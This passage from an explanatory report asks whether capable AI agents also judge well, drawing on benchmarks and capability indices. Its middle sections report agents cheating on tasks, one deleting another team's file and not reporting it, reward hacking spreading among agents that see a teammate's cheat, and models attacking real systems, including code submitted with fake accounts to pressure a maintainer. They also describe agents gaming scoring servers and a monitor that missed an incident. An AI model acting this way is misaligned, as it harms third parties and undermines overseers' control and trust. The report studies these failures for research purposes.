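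The test doesn't measure how often a model objects to sensible requests, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Suppose 2% of real requests rest on a false premise, and a model objects to 95% of those and to 5% of sensible requests. In 1,000 requests, it would object correctly 19 times and wrongly 49 times, and users would soon learn to ignore its objections. A fuller test would also include questions that sound odd but make sense.

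### Pausing before a purchase

An agent that can spend money may do something its user can't undo. An opinion piece in The Next Web describes a review of dozens of agents by Decodo, a company that works on automated access to websites. Only three, all from Amazon or OpenAI, were documented as having both a working checkout and a pause to check with the user before paying.

The review's main finding is about what companies document, which may differ from how their agents behave. A compulsory pause also limits the agent's autonomy, so it doesn't show that the agent has good judgement. An agent with good judgement would reorder the usual printer paper without asking but check before buying a non-refundable flight on an unlikely date. Until agents can reliably tell these cases apart, a compulsory pause is useful because it works even when the agent's judgement is bad.

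Users often complain that agents do too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 17.2% as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% of all the reports as severe. Nobody verified the events, and people seldom post about an agent that stopped when it should have, so the collection can't show how often agents overstep.

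### Cheating to finish a task

Agents also break rules to reach a goal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of data, and counted any action outside the tasks' set limits as cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time.

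The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures cheating on more ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary or meets the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

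| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven models that cheated least, and their models also led many of the tests of research, coding and business described earlier. Highly capable models can therefore have low rates of cheating. But the two companies may have worked harder to prevent cheating, and a more capable agent has less need to cheat because it can finish more tasks honestly. Testing agents on tasks that no model can complete honestly would remove that advantage.

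Small differences in the table mean little because each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario. The models with the highest rates must have cheated in many scenarios, at least 13 for Grok 4.7 and at least 16 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan also writes and runs the tests itself, and keeps their contents private so that developers can't train on them. As a result, outsiders can't check whether the scenarios are fair or whether they would count the same behaviour as cheating.

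*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the claim that such behaviour is a warning about higher-stakes situations. An Anthropic study from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, offers some support, since models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. But that result concerns the effects of training and doesn't show that Gray Swan's ranking would predict which models cause serious harm.

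How often a model cheats also depends on its surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, the rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record. An agent that shows restraint when tested alone may therefore show much less in a team.

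### Attacks on real targets

In 2026, agents broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents involving Claude models. The models had been working on exercises with a fictional target, and the testers had told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in the September assessment, which concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

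The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the attack. The model was evidently able to interpret the evidence, but did so less accurately when the correct conclusion would have meant stopping its work.

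A separate incident occurred in July, during a test in which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, according to its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the most serious, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

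### The replay

AISI then replayed the incident in a simulation to investigate whether Mythos 5 had attacked because it didn't realise that its target was a person (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Agents on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

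The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. Given about four of them, it usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Given all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The bandit game showed a similar gap between knowing and doing, but this case also involved a possible victim.

A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in the other three.

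Five of the other six models also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap.

To find out how common the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises, each with a specified target. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it held back, how it explained this in its written reasoning.

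| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
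| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it met or expected difficulties. A more skilled model with the same attitude might have attacked. This may partly explain why OpenAI's rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports this increase. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fake, so it might have behaved differently if it had believed they were real.

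Anthropic's models moved in the opposite direction, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the models released after it. But the newer models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs. If a model refuses because it thinks it is being tested, its refusal shows that it can identify the behaviour testers want. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall reflects better alignment.

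The rates also vary with the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The ranking matches AISI's, but the newer models look far less restrained than in AISI's results.

### Poor judgement, misaligned aims or a badly set task?

People disagree about whether such an agent judged badly, had the wrong priorities or did what a badly designed task led it to do. A simplified model of the agent's choice helps to separate these explanations. The agent goes ahead if:

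value of finishing > chance that the target is real × weight given to the harm

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 1 and gives harm to a real person a weight of 10. It should stop if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance the target is real. If it misreads the evidence and puts the chance at 2%, it attacks out of poor judgement, and correcting its estimate will stop it. An agent that gives the harm a weight of only 0.5 will attack even when it is certain the target is real, because its aims are wrong. A badly set task could mislead an agent with sound judgement and aims, for example by implying that every system it can reach is a permitted target.

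There is good evidence that the tasks contributed. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said its exercises were misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. None of the prompts in Anthropic's incidents stated which systems were off limits. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried to abandon the task but its scaffold gave it no way to stop.

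Clearer instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated 33.0% of the time with no warning against it, and 8.5% of the time when given a list of banned behaviours and threatened with automatic failure. But four models cheated more after a warning. Much of the cheating therefore happened because the instructions didn't rule it out, but some models broke explicit rules.

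Bad instructions also can't explain why models behave so differently on the same task. In AISI's 100 exercises, all eight models had a specified target, and their rates ranged from zero to 60%. The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic describes an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer to make him change his mind after he rejected its code.

Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to a case of poor judgement. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target and the model could reach it. When Anthropic reran the task with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It failed by almost never questioning its assumption, although a mistake could have hurt a real business.

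This excuse works less well for Mythos 5. If it had only misjudged whether the maintainer was real, the 16 clarifications should have stopped it. Its mistakes also all favoured continuing. AISI identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that he wasn't real. For example, models inferred that he was simulated because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. An agent that was merely bad at weighing evidence should sometimes have made mistakes that favoured his being real. Mythos 5 also used these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

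This suggests that Mythos 5 gave too much weight to finishing its task, which distorted its reading of the evidence. If so, poor judgement and misaligned aims were parts of the same failure. But the misaligned aim was narrow. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

The source of the excessive weight is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Gostev suspects the same of models that answer nonsensical questions. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more frequent during training, which is evidence against the training tasks directly rewarding it. More alignment training reduced the biased reasoning.

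Further experiments could better separate these explanations. Researchers could build matched scenarios in which recognising a real target sometimes lets the agent finish its task and sometimes requires it to stop. An agent with poor judgement would make similar errors in both, while one biased towards finishing would miss real targets mainly when recognising them meant stopping. Researchers could also give the agent a clearly marked way to report that a task has no permitted solution. If the attacks then stopped, the task's design would be a major cause. Either experiment would need to be realistic enough that the model didn't treat it as a test.

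The cause matters for how people supervise agents. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor also accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A system that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the same behaviour.

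## Do the models that act best also judge best?

Claude Mythos 5 excelled at METR's hardest software tasks, but it also tried to attack outsiders more often than any other model in AISI's simulated exercises. One model can't show whether models that act well usually judge well. OpenAI advertises both qualities in *GPT-6 Astra*, which credits its model with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work.

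Across several years of models, the better agents also seem to be better judges, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Among leading models released at about the same time, the correlation is much weaker, and a company's best agent is sometimes not its best judge. It is also unclear how much of the correlation would remain after controlling for general capability.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

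A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when they are designed to measure different abilities. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

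The psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904 and proposed that a single factor, general intelligence, lay behind it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the idea to language models. The usual method is principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, this first component captures:

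share of variation = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks, and a first component that captured 79% of the variation in scores. This shared component is the general capability factor. It would capture 8% of the variation if the 12 benchmarks were unrelated, and 81% if every pair correlated at 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that the factor captured 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models.

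### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Naam used to predict time horizons, relies on this factor to put models on one scale even if they took different tests. It describes each benchmark with a curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores.

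In an invented example with a = 0.1, an old model scores 50% on an easy exam, and a new model scores 50% on a hard one. Neither model took the other's exam, but a third model took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. By the formula, the third model is about 20 points above the easy exam and 20 points below the hard one. The new model is therefore about 40 points more capable than the old one.

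The index uses an arbitrary scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the 20 points between those two models would correspond to a horizon about 16 times as long. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes the premise that a ten-point gain means the same anywhere on the scale. It argues that the spacing depends on the statistical model's assumptions, as it does for IQ. This objection matters for claims about how fast models are improving, but much less for comparing how models rank on two tests.

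A single number also hides differences between skills, so Epoch AI calculates separate versions for maths and software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led with 167, against 164 for Astra.

### A second component for agentic work

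In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remained after removing the general factor. The first component captured about half of the variation, less than in Zhu's data. The second was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
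| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VPCT | Visual prediction | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard maths | −0.26 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and hard maths, than expected from its general capability. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

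Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

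If the correlation between agency and judgement is deep, better agents would become better judges without extra effort. If it is contingent, it would last only as long as developers kept working on judgement too. Judgement is harder to train than agency because few of its results can be checked quickly.

By 2026, Anthropic's models had become more balanced. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that they were still unusually good at software engineering, but that the maths scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

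### Is agentic skill a separate factor?

Newer analyses disagree about whether agentic skill is a separate factor. Zhu used a July 2026 leaderboard in which four of the 12 benchmarks represented professional work or multi-step tool use. Zhu decided before the analysis to count only factors larger than random data would produce, and only one factor met that standard.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four benchmarks grouped together, but the factors were closely related. The three factors explained 81% of the variation in models' scores on a hidden professional benchmark, compared with 77% for models' average scores on the other benchmarks. They also improved predictions of the academic benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to agentic work. The advantage reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods.

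*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found an agentic axis, separate from scientific knowledge, abstract puzzles and older question-answering tests. But it had scores for only 6% of the model and benchmark pairs. Repeated runs of the analysis agreed on the four axes only after the researchers added assumptions, for example that each new release in a model family usually improves on the last.

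Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group had only four models, and the share for a group that size is always at least a third.

*AgentVQA* (2026), which tests the visual skills that agents need, offers a more direct comparison. Its ranking of models correlated at only 0.59 with the ranking on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. But its ranking of 12 models on spatial planning questions correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on an interactive benchmark. Skill at acting therefore seems to differ somewhat from skill at answering exam questions, but neither kind of test measures judgement.

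### Judging arguments with LMCA

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) presents LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset built by researchers at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. It tests how well models evaluate arguments in fields such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, where experts often disagree about the right conclusion but can still recognise a bad argument.

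The dataset contains 560 texts that each take a position and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts gave 2,140 ratings using a rubric with seven dimensions, including how central, strong and correct an argument is. Suppose a text's position is that an AI without goals can't be dangerous. One objection is that a user could put the AI in a loop and have it pursue the user's goals. Another is that the text gives the wrong year for a paper. Both may be correct, but only the first counts against the conclusion, so it should get a much higher overall rating.

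Epoch AI explains that a model rates the same arguments, and its score is:

LMCA score = 100 × correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings

This score measures how well a model tells better arguments from worse ones, but not how close its ratings are to the experts' ratings. If experts rate four arguments 20, 40, 60 and 80, a model that rates them 60, 70, 80 and 90 still scores 100, even though it rates the worst one 40 points too high.

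As with TASTE, even an ideal judge would not agree perfectly with the experts. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and the researchers used their agreement to estimate that the highest achievable score is about 85.

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments in LMCA, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). A model could therefore lose points for disagreeing with Cooper even when other experts would agree with the model. However, the experts agreed with one another more than with the models, which suggests that the ratings reflect more than one person's taste. LMCA also covers only part of judgement, because the model never has to choose a goal or decide when to stop.

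### Comparing the rankings

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two smaller tests in a Conceptual Reasoning Index. ACCoRD checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example that it never thinks two events together are more likely than one of them alone. DTBench asks multiple-choice questions about decision theory. LMCA counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, which gives the index a ceiling of:

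0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6 (±2.1). To reach that score, it needed at least 56 on LMCA, even with full marks on the other two tests.

Opus 5 also led a broader ranking, the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of economically useful tasks. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the index and tests AI models, gave it 61 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The models below it ranked differently on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were each their company's best model on many other benchmarks, but not on that one. Fable 5's score also includes some of Opus 5's answers, because the researchers used Opus 5 whenever Fable 5 refused a question.

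The models rank differently again on other kinds of judgement. On TASTE, Fable 5 beat Opus 5, though Opus 5 scored close to chance. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but Astra cheated less in Gray Swan's tests. These gaps are small enough that measurement error could explain some of the changes in rank.

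Even if the correlation were perfect, the best models might not judge well enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that led its capabilities index.

The two rankings agree much better when the models compared were released further apart. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, while METR's time horizons have kept doubling, so a model from 2026 will usually beat one from 2024 on both. But any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate over time, even if neither affects the other. Epoch AI gives this warning about METR's time horizons. Its data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

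### Does general capability explain the link?

General capability could be a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes acting and judging improve together. Researchers can allow for it by calculating a partial correlation, which estimates how closely agency and judgement would be related among models with the same general capability:

partial correlation = (r_AJ − r_AG × r_JG) / √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_JG²))

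Here r_AJ is the correlation between agency and judgement, r_AG is the correlation between agency and general capability, and r_JG is the correlation between judgement and general capability. Suppose these are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. The partial correlation is:

(0.7 − 0.72) / √(0.19 × 0.36) ≈ −0.08

In this invented example, the strong correlation of 0.7 between acting well and judging well disappears among equally capable models. Knowing which of them is the better agent would barely help predict which is the better judge.

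The result is sensitive to small errors. If the correlation between agency and judgement were 0.8 instead of 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.31. The result also depends on how well the index measures general capability, because an imperfect index removes only part of the confounding. If a fifth of the variation in the index were random error, the same three abilities would appear to have a partial correlation of about 0.30, although the true figure is −0.08.

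Controlling for capability can also hide a real benefit of training models to act. If practice at acting makes a model more capable in general, and this improves its judgement, then general capability is a step between acting and judging rather than a separate cause of both. Controlling for it would remove this effect, so the partial correlation could be near zero even if the training improved judgement. The Epoch index makes this problem worse because some of its benchmarks are agentic.

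*AGC-Bench* (2026) found that a single creativity factor explained 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. A single factor still explained 76.8% after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They controlled for only this one kind of reasoning, so other parts of general capability could still explain the factor.

Release date is a simpler control, and it accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor in Zhu's data. Controlling for it lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true fall could be zero. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same period, which is also the comparison a buyer choosing between current models needs.

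### How a noisy test can hide a link

Random error can also make a real link look weak. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models, and:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

A model that scores near 50% on TASTE's 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5.2 percentage points. Suppose the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of three points. The reliability of their scores, meaning the share of the variance that reflects real differences in accuracy, would then be 3² / (3² + 5.2²), or about 0.25. Even if the other test measured agency perfectly, a true correlation of 0.8 between agency and judgement would appear as 0.4. With 19 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.72, which is consistent with no link.

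Leading agents' near-chance scores on TASTE are therefore weak evidence that acting and judging are unrelated. LMCA has many more ratings, so it is better suited to comparing models. Adding more models from the same period would also help.

A link between acting well and judging well can also fail to show up in success rates because an agent uses good judgement badly. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested programs that advise an agent on whether its work is finished. The best of them, Jev, rated a successful run higher than a failed one about 78% of the time, compared with 60% for a small language model. But Jev's estimates were far too low. On average, it put the chance that the work was finished at 50%, although 87% of the runs had succeeded, and it recommended further checks in 29 of 53 cases. Such advice made the agents more expensive but no more successful.

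### Looking for a capabilities spike

If agents are much better at tasks that can be checked quickly than at tasks that need judgement, their detailed results should show it. Researchers call such unevenness the "capabilities spike". A popular explanation is that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas.

In 2026, a researcher looked for the spike within METR's time-horizon tasks. GPT-5.4 explored each task and graded it on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent could cheaply check its own score or had to invent a new approach. The researcher then measured how far the success of four leading models differed from what their time horizons predicted:

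difference = actual success rate − predicted success rate

For example, if models usually complete 60% of tasks of a certain length but 80% of those with a quick check, the 20-point difference would suggest that quick checks help.

Before seeing the full results, the researcher named three properties as the most promising. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was predicted. Among the other properties, the only significant one was whether models could solve a task by combining approaches they already knew. Models did somewhat better on those tasks, but the effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures. With so many comparisons, it could easily be luck.

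The researcher still believes the spike is real, partly because of records of the agents' work. The agents seemed strongest on tasks that resembled their training or let them improve a solution step by step, and weakest when they needed a new idea. The test may not have shown this because GPT-5.4 graded most properties as yes or no, and because a model that cheated scored zero even on a task it could have solved honestly.

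The most important limitation is probably that METR's set contains only tasks a computer can grade. If agents succeeded at 80% of these tasks but only 30% of tasks a computer can't grade, the study could not show the difference. The result is therefore poor evidence against a gap between execution and judgement, though it does suggest that simple properties of a task don't explain much of how agents perform within the set.

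### Unequal steps in time horizons

Comparing judgement with time horizons also assumes that horizons measure agents' ability properly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, f:

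log odds of success = model's ability − β × f(log of human time)

They found that the curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the calculation.

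This matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and their estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. So METR's figures are a good way to rank models on these tasks, even where they are misleading as lengths of time. But another flat or steep stretch could appear as METR adds longer tasks.

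Repeated attempts at the same task gave surprisingly little new information. If attempts were independent, a model would have succeeded at every attempt at a task or failed at every one in about 60% of cases. This happened in 83% of cases. Models tend to either succeed consistently at a task or fail consistently, so testers learn more from adding tasks than from repeating them.

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions about whether a horizon measures what people want it to measure, and answer two. The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well overall, but equal increases in that time don't always mean equal progress. They assume that the tasks represent the ability people want to measure, and that assumption is the main doubt when the ability is judgement.

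Time horizons also can't be used to tell when an agent goes wrong during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that time horizons describe whether agents have succeeded by the end of tasks of different lengths. A researcher could infer what happens during a ten-hour task only by assuming that its first hour is like a one-hour task, and a similar assumption failed in a controlled test. An agent could fail the ten-hour task because it chose a hopeless design in the first ten minutes or because it made a programming error in the last hour, and a researcher would need the record of the run to tell which.

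## Can fast trial and error stand in for judgement?

An agent that chooses a hopeless design in the first ten minutes loses little if it finds out quickly and can start again. When attempts take little time and compute, an agent with poor judgement may be able to make so many that one succeeds anyway.

### The price of an attempt

Suppose each of an agent's ideas works with probability p, independently of the others. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, the agent needs this many attempts:

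n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

In this invented example, an agent whose ideas work 2% of the time needs 114 attempts, and one whose ideas work 10% of the time needs 22. The value of the second agent's better judgement depends on the price of an attempt:

| Cost per attempt | Agent with 2% success | Agent with 10% success | Saving from better judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,280 | $440 | $1,840 |
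| $1,000 | $114,000 | $22,000 | $92,000 |
| $1 million | $114 million | $22 million | $92 million |

A company would barely notice the difference at $20 an attempt, but at $1 million an attempt the difference could determine whether it can afford the project. Delays also add up. If the agents make one attempt at a time and each attempt takes half an hour, the weaker agent needs 57 hours and the stronger one 11. If each attempt takes a week, the weaker agent needs more than two years and the stronger one about five months. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait but costs just as much.

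The formula often overstates how well trial and error works. Similar ideas tend to fail together, so trying 114 versions of one bad idea may be little more likely to succeed than trying one. The formula also assumes that the agent always recognises a success. Suppose a test passes every good idea but also 3% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, the weaker agent would have 20 good ones and about 29 bad ones pass, so most of its apparent successes would be false. The stronger agent would have 100 good ones and 27 bad ones pass. Fast attempts therefore reduce the need to judge ideas in advance, but they make it more important to judge the results well.

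### Nine agents against two researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment that relied on many cheap attempts. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. It stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers measured success by how much of the gap between teacher and student a training method recovered:

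gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a method that brings the student to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and recovered 23%. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days. They proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum, and a server scored each idea. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

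This doesn't show that an agent has better ideas than a researcher. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they had a total of 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. Anthropic itself suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of taste.

The agents still benefited from some direction. Each one began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight the training gives to each example. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the people had. More detailed direction made the results worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did much worse than agents that were free to test an idea on a small scale before running larger experiments.

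The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not seen, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. Their second-best method recovered 75% in maths but made coding performance worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system it uses for its own products, and found no statistically significant improvement. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* puts the gain at 0.5 points. Anthropic tested one method with one simple way of scoring, so another might have worked. But it warns that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given.

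Some agents exploited the scoring as well. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Another worked out the test's answers by submitting different guesses and watching how the score changed, according to The Decoder. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. When agents make hundreds of attempts to raise one score, some attempts will raise it without improving what it is meant to measure, so somebody has to check for this.

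In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical. The evidence supports that conclusion for problems that can be scored quickly and objectively. People deliberately chose such a problem for the experiment, and Anthropic acknowledges that most problems in its field are much less tidy.

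### Does it help to start from a human idea?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger experiment on the value of human direction. Agents had to correct ten faults in small language models, such as flattering users or making false statements when the models could give the correct information. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching for better training methods. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single graphics processor.

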